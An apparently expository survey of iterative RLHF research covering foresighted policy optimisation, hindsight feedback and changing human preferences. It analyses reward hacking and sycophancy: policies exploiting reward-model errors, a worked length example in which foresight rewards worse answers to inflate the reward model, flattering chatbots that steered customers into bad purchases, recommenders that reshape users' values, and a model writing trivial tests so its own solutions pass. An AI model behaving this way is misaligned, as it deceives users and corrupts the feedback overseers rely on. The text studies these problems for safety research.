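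These runs are good evidence that repeated selection concentrates a real generator's output and that reference data counteract it, but they are weak evidence about moving preferences. At $\kappa = 0.01$, the user still has 82% of the original taste vector after 20 rounds, and Wei and colleagues attribute the differences between mixtures to $\eta$ rather than to changes in taste. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem for fixed preferences also predicts that an airplane lover gets airplanes and a cat lover gets cats. With tastes moving this slowly, the two users still want different things in the runs with 90% real images, so those runs cannot confirm a shared equilibrium of model and user, even though the two image distributions look alike. Raising $\kappa$ to 0.3 slowed concentration, because the user's taste first moved towards the even mixture that the generator was still producing, which weakened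 the selection.

A clearer test would start with the user and the model disagreeing, as in the example of long and short answers, and check whether the user's initial favourite still wins.

Wei and colleagues extend both lock-in and the unique equilibrium to continuous spaces, so the finite list of outputs matters little here. Lock-in depends on the assumption that taste moves towards the average output. They discuss variants in which people adapt more slowly when the gap is large, adapt at random, or belong to groups with different tastes, but in all of them people come to like what they see. If readers instead tired of a familiar style, their tastes would move away from it, which would work against lock-in.

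## What does a policy update miss when it treats the reward model as fixed?

A myopic update ignores how the new policy's responses will change the next reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show that accounting for this change adds one term to the gradient. The term, which they call *parameter steering*, is the effect of the policy's outputs on the reward model later trained on them.

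### A game with a leader and a follower

Gauthier and colleagues describe the loop as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes its best response. The policy leads by determining which responses the raters see, and the reward model follows by fitting the feedback. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) traces this order of play to STA-RLHF, a 2024 method by Makar-Limanov and colleagues. Gauthier and colleagues add a formula for the leader's gradient that separates the effect of steering from the rest.

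Let $\omega$ be the policy's parameters and $\theta$ the reward model's, and leave out the prompt. To keep the algebra short, suppose first that raters score single responses, so that the reward model can learn $s$ directly by squared error:

$$\mathcal L(\omega,\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\omega}\big[\ell(y;\theta)\big]+\Omega(\theta),\qquad \ell(y;\theta)=\tfrac12\big(r_\theta(y)-s(y)\big)^2,$$

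where $\Omega$ is a regularisation term. The loss depends on $\omega$ because the policy determines which responses the average covers. (The paper writes $\theta$ for the policy, $\phi$ for the reward model and $U$ for $s$.)

The follower's best response is $\theta^*(\omega)$, the $\theta$ that minimises this loss. The leader's objective is then

$$F(\omega)=J_\beta\big(\omega,\theta^*(\omega)\big).$$

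The myopic update differentiates $J_\beta$ with $\theta$ held fixed. The full derivative of $F$ also counts the change in $\theta^*$.

### Deriving the steering term

By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dF}{d\omega}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial J_\beta}{\partial\omega}}_{\text{usual policy gradient}}+\underbrace{(\nabla_\theta J_\beta)^\top\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\omega}}_{\text{parameter steering}}.$$

To find $d\theta^*/d\omega$, start from the fact that the loss is flat at its minimum, so $\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\omega,\theta^*(\omega))=0$ for every $\omega$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\omega$ gives

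$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\omega}+\nabla^2_{\theta\omega}\mathcal L=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\omega}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta\omega}\mathcal L.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to $\theta$. This step requires the loss to be *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum.

The result becomes easier to interpret with an *influence function*, a tool from robust statistics. It measures how the fitted parameters move when one response gets slightly more weight in the training data:

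$$\mathcal I(y)=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(y;\theta^*).$$

Raising the probability of $y$ gives it more weight in the next training set, so the total movement of $\theta^*$ is an average of influences:

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\omega}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\omega}\Big[\mathcal I(y)\,\big(\nabla_\omega\log\pi_\omega(y)\big)^\top\Big].$$

Now let $\bar g=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\omega}[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)]$, the direction in which $\theta$ would have to move to raise the policy's average reward fastest. The steering term is

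$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\omega}\big[\langle\bar g,\mathcal I(y)\rangle\,\nabla_\omega\log\pi_\omega(y)\big].$$

The usual policy gradient has the same form, with $r(y)$ in place of the inner product (plus the KL term). So the two add up, and the full gradient equals an ordinary policy gradient with a different reward:

$$\tilde r(y)=r(y)+\langle\bar g,\mathcal I(y)\rangle.$$

This is the *effective reward*. A response earns $r(y)$ for itself, plus the amount by which training on it would raise the average reward of everything the policy writes. For squared error, $\nabla_\theta\ell=(r-s)\nabla_\theta r$, which gives

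$$\tilde r(y)=r(y)-k(y)\,\big(r(y)-s(y)\big),\qquad k(y)=\bar g^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta r(y).$$

The factor $k(y)$ measures how much a correction to $y$ carries over to the policy's typical responses. When $k(y)$ is positive, an overrated response loses effective reward and an underrated one gains it. When $k(y)$ equals 1, the effective reward is $s(y)$.

### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues attribute a failure they call *alignment collapse* to dropping the steering term. The policy exploits the reward model's errors, retraining does not repair them, and the loop ends up far from what raters want. This differs from the oscillation and entropy collapse that Chen and colleagues found, which occur even when the win rates are known exactly.

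The paper's main text says that retraining on exploited responses reinforces the errors. That seems too strong, because training on an overrated response with accurate labels lowers its reward. An appendix explains more convincingly that by the time the reward model has corrected its error in one region, the policy has moved to another where the reward is still wrong.

They prove one case of collapse for a linear reward model. A response is a vector $y$, its reward is $\theta^\top y$, and a penalty of $\frac{\beta}{2}\|y\|^2$ replaces the KL penalty. The myopic optimum is $y=\theta/\beta$, which points in the same direction as $\theta$. The reward model then takes a gradient step on that one response, which changes $\theta$ by a multiple of $y$. This changes the length of $\theta$ but not its direction, so any initial error in direction remains.

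For example, suppose raters most like a point at distance 3 from the origin, with $s=10\,e^{-0.2\,d^2}$ at distance $d$ from that point. Let $\beta=0.2$, and let $\theta$ start small and 30 degrees away from the direction of that point. Without weight decay, the policy settles where $s$ and the learned reward are both about 3.65, although $s$ reaches 6.4 at the best point along the policy's line. The reward model therefore scores the policy's only response exactly right but is wrong about which direction would increase $s$ from there.

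A foresighted update would value each move by the reward after refitting, which in this example equals $s$. It would settle where $s$ is about 9.96. But computing that update requires knowing $s$ at responses that raters have not yet judged. (More varied responses would also have exposed the error.)

Myopic updates do not usually cause collapse. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of ordinary iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model in place of the raters. Over-optimisation shrank each round, mostly over the first three. In round one, policies' scores from the 7-billion-parameter model fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In round four, policies restarted from the base model still scored above zero in that range.

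The best method kept all the old comparisons and restarted the policy from the base model in every round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in round two and did not recover, with an average score no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Both remedies work without a steering term. Restarting stops the policy from carrying its exploits into the next round, and keeping the old comparisons stops the reward model from losing its earlier corrections.

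### Foresighted policy optimisation

As a remedy, Gauthier and colleagues propose *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), which adds the steering term back to the objective with a weight $c$ (the paper's $\gamma$). They give three forms of FPO.

| Form | Correction for squared error | Needs the true preferences for the correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\langle\bar g,\mathcal I(y)\rangle$ | Yes, and the inverse Hessian |
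| Relaxed | $-\big(r(y)-s(y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\theta r(y)\rVert^2$ | Yes |
| Lookahead | $r_t(y)-r_{t-1}(y)$ | No |

The exact form is impractical because the Hessian of a large reward model is too big to invert. The relaxed form replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, replaces the average gradient $\bar g$ with the response's own gradient, and uses the current $\theta$ instead of the fully refitted one. Up to a factor of the learning rate, the result is the change in a response's reward after one small training step on that same response. TracIn, a method for tracing the effect of training examples, estimates the same quantity.

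The relaxed form still contains $s$, which nobody observes, so the lookahead form estimates the correction from the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered a response's reward, the earlier reward was probably too high, so the response gets a penalty. Raters still have to label the data for retraining, but the policy update needs no extra labels.

For comparisons, let $m=r(y)-r(y')$ be the learned margin over a response $y'$ from the reference policy, and let $\delta=\sigma(m)-P(y\succ y')$ be the reward model's overconfidence in $y$. The relaxed correction becomes

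$$-\delta\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta r(y),\,\nabla_\theta m\big\rangle,$$

and the lookahead form replaces $\delta$ with an estimate from the last change in the margin:

$$\hat\delta=-\frac{m_t-m_{t-1}}{\lVert\nabla_\theta m_t\rVert^2+\varepsilon}.$$

Rewriting the relaxed objective for squared error shows how much it depends on the true preferences:

$$r-c\,(r-s)\lVert\nabla_\theta r\rVert^2=\big(1-c\lVert\nabla_\theta r\rVert^2\big)\,r+c\lVert\nabla_\theta r\rVert^2\,s.$$

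So the policy maximises a weighted mixture of the learned reward and the true judgement. In the paper's linear simulation, $c=0.1$ and the squared gradient at the raters' favourite point is 12, so the weights there are $-0.2$ on the learned reward and $1.2$ on the true judgement. With these weights, we would expect the policy to find what raters like.

### Results in simulation

The main simulation represents each response as a point in ten dimensions, with true judgement $s$ peaking at 10. The reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy takes 15 gradient steps, and the reward model then trains on the last 50 samples, five of them new. The standard policy first moves towards the peak and then drifts away, while the policy with the relaxed correction converges to it. This advantage held across five random seeds, but this experiment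 also gave the correction access to $s$.

The ablations are more informative because they change only the standard method. Widening both hidden layers to 256 units largely removed the collapse. Raising the number of stored samples from 1 to 500 did not consistently help, but keeping every sample brought the standard policy close to the peak. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that keeping all the data works best. Collapse in this setting seems to come from a reward model that is too small or forgets too much. The steering term is one way to compensate.

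Gauthier and colleagues also found that the strong-convexity assumption failed in this simulation, since the Hessian had a negative eigenvalue at all 81 checkpoints they examined. Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity still gave a similar correction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 between the resulting policy gradients. This supports the first simplification in the relaxed form. It is only weak evidence for replacing the average gradient with the response's own, because the policy's samples here are nearly identical, so the two gradients almost coincide.

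### Results with a language model

The language-model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy generated eight candidate answers of at most 32 tokens to one prompt, the method selected one answer, and the policy trained on it. Standard training selected the candidate with the highest learned reward, while FPO added its correction to that reward before selecting. The reward model was a DeBERTa network in which only the final layer was trained. A frozen copy of the Llama model supplied the preferences.

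Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

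The relaxed form's large advantage is hard to attribute to foresight, because its correction used the frozen model's preferences for all eight candidates, while standard training used only the learned reward. A baseline that picked the candidate with the highest preference score would separate the effect of foresight from that of better information, but the paper reports none. The preference score measures how probable an answer is under the frozen Llama model, so favouring high-scoring answers keeps the policy close to its starting point. This alone could reduce over-optimisation.

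Caution may also explain some of the relaxed policy's wins. The judge was told to punish confident false statements, and the policy sometimes declined to answer easy questions. It failed to name the United Arab Emirates from a plain description, though both other policies named it.

The lookahead comparison is fairer, but its result is much weaker. The lookahead policy won on 29.6% of the 817 questions, lost on 24.6% and tied on 45.8%. The one-sided $p$-value is 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was trained only once, so these $p$-values account for variation between questions but not between training runs.

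The evidence that the lookahead estimate works as intended is stronger. The estimate had the same sign as the true overconfidence for 92.7% of 3,649 candidates, and the correction changed the selected answer in 224 of the 500 iterations. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed near 49% for all three policies.

Gauthier and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and the whole pipeline ran on a laptop in about ten hours. Because the backbone was frozen, the policy could influence only one layer of the reward model, which limits what the experiment can show. Freezing the backbone also makes the comparison loss convex in the trained weights, so the experiment does not test the non-convex case, where the theory is least secure.

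### Could foresight teach a policy to corrupt its reward model?

Unlike a myopic update, a foresighted one gives the policy an incentive to influence later reward models. Because the leader's objective $F$ measures learned reward rather than raters' judgments, the policy might gain by making the reward model worse.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this kind of incentive in general. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, as when a news recommender changes what its users like to read. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if the shift would improve performance. It is *hidden* if the algorithm would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and *revealed* otherwise. In these terms, a myopic update hides the incentive to steer the reward model, and FPO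 deliberately reveals it.

In one test, Krueger and colleagues had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating reduces the current reward by 0.5 and adds 1 to the next. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. This selection exposed the agents to the long-term incentive, and with large populations they often learned to cooperate, although each learner still trained only on its immediate reward.

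Even without this outer loop, an agent trained by Q-learning cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it tended to be cooperating when the reward for its earlier cooperation arrived. Myopia is evidently harder to guarantee than it looks. A developer who tries many RLHF settings and keeps the run with the highest learned reward may be selecting for steering, as the outer loop does.

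In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy faster and also changed users' interests faster and further. The incentive had a visible effect only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. Rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own influence, mostly solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work for the recommender.

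Whether FPO creates a harmful incentive depends on the sign of the steering term. Gauthier and colleagues note that a response gets a bonus if training on it pushes the reward model towards overestimating it. But they argue that in practice the term does the opposite, lowering overrated responses and raising underrated ones, because retraining will do the same to their rewards.

For squared error, there is a good argument for their view. If the reward model includes an unregularised constant term, the best fit has zero average error on the policy's own responses. The average learned reward then equals the average of $s$, so a foresighted policy cannot raise one without raising the other.

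Comparisons remove this protection, because a constant cancels out of every difference. Suppose there is no KL penalty and the reward model uses only length, scoring a response as $\theta\times(\text{length})$, with length $-1$ for brief, $0$ for medium and $1$ for long. The reference response is always medium. Raters like long and medium responses equally, but a brief response loses to a medium one 88% of the time. The policy writes long responses 80% of the time and brief ones 20%.

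The raters' rejection of brief responses makes length look valuable, and the fitted $\theta$ is 0.31. The exact steering term then gives:

| Response | Learned reward | Exact steering term | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.31 | $-0.19$ | 0.12 |
| Brief | $-0.31$ | $+0.75$ | 0.44 |

The brief response is worse but has the higher effective reward, because writing it trains the reward model to score length more highly, which raises the scores of all the long responses. The optimal foresighted policy writes brief responses about 25% of the time, purely to keep $\theta$ high. A myopic update would move towards writing only long responses, which is the better policy. So the exact correction can create an incentive that critics of foresight would fear, to write worse responses in order to raise the scores of others.

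The relaxed form does not do so here because it considers only how training on a response changes that response's own reward, and so ignores the benefit to the long responses. At $c=1$, it subtracts 0.08 from long responses and 0.30 from brief ones. Gauthier and colleagues substitute the response's own gradient to make the method computationally practical, but this also removes much of the incentive to manipulate. The relaxed correction always lowers overrated responses for squared error, but this is not guaranteed for comparisons, because $\langle\nabla_\theta r(y),\nabla_\theta m\rangle$ can be negative when the two responses share features and the reference response has more of them.

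The lookahead form carries an additional risk because it relies on the latest change in the reward model being a correction. If a poor response wins a comparison by luck, its reward rises, and the lookahead form adds a bonus for the rise.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition under which steering of this kind is impossible. The paper calls a learning process *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change the reward it expects to learn, and *uninfluenceable* if the learned reward depends only on facts about the environment. In its example, a child who wants career advice knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, so the child can choose the answer by choosing which parent to ask. The length example is riggable in the same way, since the share of brief responses determines $\theta$.

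If the reward model could represent the raters' judgements exactly and had ample data on every kind of response, its fit would no longer depend on the mix of responses in its data. The steering term would then be zero, so the policy could gain nothing from manipulation and foresight would have nothing to correct. Using a larger reward model and keeping all past comparisons both move training towards this condition. These were the two changes that reduced collapse in Gauthier and colleagues' simulation, and they look like a safer first step than foresight.

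Where foresight is still needed, an overseer outside the optimiser can supply it. *MONA* (2025) deliberately keeps the updates myopic and adds a reward for actions that an overseer expects to be useful later. The policy can then learn far-sighted behaviour that the overseer understands, but gains nothing from long-term strategies that the overseer does not understand. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a related reason for outside judgement, since without it an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other can settle on shared shortcuts.

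## What does feedback given on the spot leave out?

So far the learner's target has been $s$, the rater's immediate judgement. A reward model could reproduce $s$ perfectly and still train an assistant whose advice people regret. The gap between $s$ and the long-run value $U$ is

$$b(x,y) = s(x,y) - U(x,y).$$

Comparisons contain two kinds of error, and only one of them shrinks with more data. *Noise* is the randomness in each choice. The Bradley-Terry model allows for it, and the error it causes in an estimated win rate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ comparisons. *Bias* is the gap $b$. It enters every comparison of the same two responses in the same way, so it doesn't average out. (Since only differences count, the harm comes from overrating some responses more than others.)

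Suppose someone asks whether their business plan is sound. An honest answer has $U = 1$ and a flattering one has $U = 0$, but the flattering answer's on-the-spot score $s$ is higher by 0.5, so it wins 62% of comparisons. After ten comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that the honest answer has won more of them, and after a thousand, the chance is close to zero. More data therefore makes the learner more confident in the wrong ranking. With $\beta = 0.2$ and a reference policy that writes both answers equally often, the optimal policy for $s$ flatters 92% of the time, while the optimal policy for $U$ flatters 0.7% of the time. Exploration cannot close this gap if it only collects more comparisons of the same kind.

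### Letting the rater see what happened

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on immediate feedback increases the size of $b$. The value of advice depends on what the user does with it and on what happens next. A rater who judges at the end of a conversation has to predict both, partly from what the assistant has just told them. Training therefore favours answers that raise the rater's expectations, whether or not those expectations are accurate.

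In simplified form, let $a(y)$ be the decision that a user makes after reading $y$, and let $u(o)$ be the worth of the outcome $o$. The two kinds of feedback are then

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim p_{\text{user}}(\cdot\mid a(y),\,y)}[u(o)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim p_{\text{world}}(\cdot\mid a(y))}[u(o)].$$

In the first, $y$ affects both the decision and the user's belief about how the decision will turn out. In the second, it affects only the decision.

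Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes, because waiting for real ones is slow and exposing people to bad ones is unethical. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a user reads the advice and decides, a language model generates the outcome without seeing the conversation, and the evaluator compares responses knowing the outcome. They argue that the simulator's mistakes are harmless in one respect, since nothing the assistant writes can change them. That seems right about persuasion, and RLHS removes the bias that an answer creates in its reader. But a policy can still exploit the simulator's own biases. If the simulator overestimates how long one brand of television lasts, the policy is rewarded for recommending that brand.

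The accompanying theorem bounds the error from limiting how far ahead the evaluator sees. If future rewards are discounted by a factor $\nu$ per step and lie in a range of width $R$, cutting hindsight off after $N$ steps changes the difference in value between two responses by at most $\nu^{N+1}R/(1-\nu)$. With $\nu = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, the bound is about 1.1 for 20 steps and 0.05 for 50. It accounts only for the outcomes after the cutoff, not for errors in the simulation.

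### Results with simulated and human customers

The main experiments used a shopping chatbot. A customer needs one feature, such as 8K resolution, and chooses among three products or buys nothing. Only the chatbot has the full product table. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores $-1$. Any other purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the evaluator and the simulator, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons.

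The evaluator receives limited information about the outcome under *partial hindsight*, such as whether the purchased product has the feature, and full information under *oracle hindsight*. The results below are for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from $-1$ to 1. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used here to maximise the score from a separate reward model.

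| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | $-0.71$ |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | $-0.51$ |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of $-0.71$ is possible only if at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the one feature they needed. Those customers were almost perfectly satisfied when they bought it. PPO did significantly worse than DPO under immediate feedback, which fits the idea that stronger optimisation of a biased signal does more damage. Both methods learned from a dataset gathered in advance, so the results provide little evidence about collecting fresh comparisons.

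Partial hindsight can leave users unaware of a better option. In one test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight described the \$950 model as the only suitable one, although a \$770 model also had adjustable racks. The purchase scores 0.81 by the formula above, yet the customer would learn only that the racks adjust. Oracle hindsight would also reveal the cheaper model, and in the simulations it aligned satisfaction with utility. Real users seldom learn that much about the options they turned down.

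Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. Each person went through one of ten shopping scenarios, rated the chatbot, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
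|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | $-0.16$ | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The chatbots' immediate ratings are nearly identical, so a developer who compared only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

This is good evidence that immediate ratings can hide bad advice, and somewhat weaker evidence about training on people's hindsight, since a language model supplied all the training labels. Liang and colleagues compared the model with people on ten scenarios, and it agreed with the human majority in every one. That is encouraging, but it would not be surprising even if the true rate of agreement were 80%. The participants also spent no money of their own, and the median session lasted under five minutes. Their "hindsight" was a message about whether the television had 8K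 resolution, which is about as clear as a consequence can be.

### Asking the same person again

A more direct way to measure $b$ is to ask people for ratings again after they have used the advice. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension, BITE, to do this. It prompts users for ratings after conversations on nine topics, including shopping, travel and homework. When a user later opens an email that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows the conversation again and prompts for new ratings. It also requests permission to share the browsing history from the time in between.

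Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 of those 71 conversations and fell in 32 of the 40. Accuracy ratings changed less often, but 20 of the 23 changes were downward. One participant, an estate agent, confidently emailed colleagues ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

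These changes are in the same direction as Liang and colleagues' results, but the pilot cannot establish the size of the effect. The drop in trust had the lowest $p$-value of the five rating dimensions, 0.045, which would not remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. There was no control group, and one participant said that the repeated questions had made them more critical of the chatbot's praise. An email that mentions the same trip also does not show that the user followed the advice.

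The pilot showed that an extension can collect delayed judgements, about nine pairs per person in two weeks. Nobody trained a model on these ratings, so it is still untested whether such a model would serve people better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In *expanding on sycophancy*, its second post about what went wrong, OpenAI describes a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

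The first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI withdrew the whole update in about 24 hours, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. OpenAI also said it would revise its feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, offline evaluations before release missed the problem and some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but good results with users in A/B tests persuaded OpenAI to launch. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the measures in such tests. These are mostly the same sort of on-the-spot reaction that the new reward signal used, so the tests would tend to share its bias and miss the problems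 it caused.

The episode is suggestive evidence, but it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data, because several things changed at once and OpenAI reversed them together. OpenAI also notes that this data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The problem seems to have been how much weight the data had relative to other signals, and setting that weight is harder than deciding whether to use the data at all.

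### How far ahead must a user look?

A user who knows that an algorithm learns from their behaviour can refuse things they enjoy so that they get better things later. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) shows when this is worthwhile.

In the model, a user's deliberate "system 2" determines whether they engage with an item, and their impulsive "system 1" determines for how long. The algorithm tries to maximize engagement. Suppose someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. The singer's songs (item $a$) keep them listening longer, but calm music (item $b$) is more rewarding, so $r_a < r_b$. Engagement time corresponds to $s$, and reward corresponds to $U$. The user's tastes stay fixed during a session, unlike in the models where tastes change in response to what the algorithm shows.

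Shirali treats this as a Stackelberg game with the user as leader. Users commit to how often they will engage with each item, and the algorithm, which knows these strategies, responds as well as it can. Suppose that most other users really do prefer the singer, so the algorithm plays the singer by default. Our listener has two sensible strategies. They can accept the singer every time, which is worth

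$$r_a + \nu r_a + \nu^2 r_a + \dots = \frac{r_a}{1-\nu},$$

where $\nu$ is now the user's discount factor per interaction. Or they can refuse the first song, get nothing from it, and reveal that they want something else. The algorithm then plays calm music from the second interaction on, for a total of $\nu r_b/(1-\nu)$. Refusing is better when $\nu r_b > r_a$. In terms of the user's effective horizon, $1/(1-\nu)$, the condition is

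$$\frac{1}{1-\nu} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}.$$

With $r_b = 1$ and $r_a = 0.8$, the user must look more than 5 interactions ahead, and with $r_a = 0.95$, more than 20. A user with a shorter horizon keeps accepting the singer and loses more with every interaction, while a foresighted user takes a loss only once. The user must look furthest ahead when the two items are almost equally good, though each wrong recommendation then causes only a small loss. If enough other users share the listener's preference, the algorithm can learn to play calm music from the start, and the listener doesn't need this foresight.

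A button that signals disinterest at a small cost $c$ makes this easier. Without it, the user has to give up the whole song to send a message. With it, they can press the button and still play the singer some of the time, as long as they do so rarely enough that the singer doesn't pay for the algorithm. If $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ are the average engagement times, the required horizon falls to

$$\frac{r_b - \big(r_a\,\ell_b/\ell_a - c\big)}{r_b - r_a}.$$

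For $r_a = 0.8$, $r_b = 1$, $c = 0.05$ and a singer who holds attention twice as long as calm music, this is 3.25 interactions instead of 5. Using the button has to inconvenience the user a little, but not too much. In this example, the advantage disappears once $c$ reaches 0.4.

These theorems describe a simplified market and are not backed by experiments. They assume that users know exactly what is good for them and that the algorithm already knows how every type of user behaves. Real listeners may not know that the algorithm learns from a refusal, and if they don't, the burden is heavier than the formula suggests. The result is still a reason to give users a separate way to record deliberate judgements, so that a system need not infer everything from what they do on impulse.

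### Would a longer horizon cure the problem?

If short-term feedback is the trouble, an obvious remedy is to train the AI on long-term satisfaction. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why this can backfire. They extend the Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent that acts step by step in a changing environment. In their version, called a *dynamic-reward* decision process, each action can change the person as well as the environment. Let $h_t$ be the person's state of mind at step $t$, $z_t$ the state of the environment and $a_t$ the AI's action. Long-term satisfaction is then the sum

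$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{h_t}(z_t, a_t, z_{t+1}),$$

in which each step gets the score that the person would give it at the time. Since $h_t$ depends on earlier actions, an AI can raise the sum by making the person easier to please.

In their main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores the first at $-100$, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further one at $+100$. Influencing him has a net score of $-100$ over one step, so a one-step optimiser would leave him alone, but the net score is 0 over two steps and positive over three or more.

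Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a deterministic environment and a person with two possible reward functions, where the change from one to the other is irreversible. If the best average reward after the change is higher than any average available without it, every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough. This is because influencing the person loses reward only once, while the gain repeats, so the total gain eventually exceeds the loss.

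Short horizons cause problems too. Clickbait increases engagement now but reduces trust later, so a one-step recommender always chooses it. A longer horizon corrects this mistake by taking the later harm into account, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also makes other kinds of influence possible or more rewarding, so no single horizon is safe for every application.

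Changing whose evaluation counts does not remove the difficulty either. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Evaluation that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early views, and can still change the person |
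| Natural shifts | What the person would have thought without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their views |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Allows clickbait and limits capability |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer selects as correct | Someone has to make that choice |
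| Unambiguous desirability | Every view the person could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

The examples are small and hand-built, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often. They also expose a problem with the definition of $U$. "What people endorse in the long run" is close to the final-reward objective, and an AI may have shaped the person who does the endorsing. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant finds that soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly and truly content, which would have horrified her at the start.

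Hindsight feedback would not reveal this. It works in the shopping experiments because the customer's requirement never changes, and the outcome only corrects a false belief about the product. When an interaction changes what a person values, their later judgement may be better informed or may just be a result of that influence.

### Keeping optimisation short and approval long

*MONA*, the method that leaves foresight to an overseer, takes the opposite approach to training on outcomes. "Myopic" here refers to the steps within one task, such as writing a test and then writing the program that must pass it. At each step, the policy maximises

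$$r^{I} + r^{A},$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. Rewards from later steps do not flow back to earlier ones.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a solution, and part of its reward came from passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write correct but trivial tests and solutions that passed them. These solutions earned a high measured reward but did poorly on hidden tests. *MONA* kept the same rewards but did not use the reward for the solution to train the test-writing step. It scored lower on the measured reward and higher on the hidden tests, and this difference appeared across ten training runs of each method.

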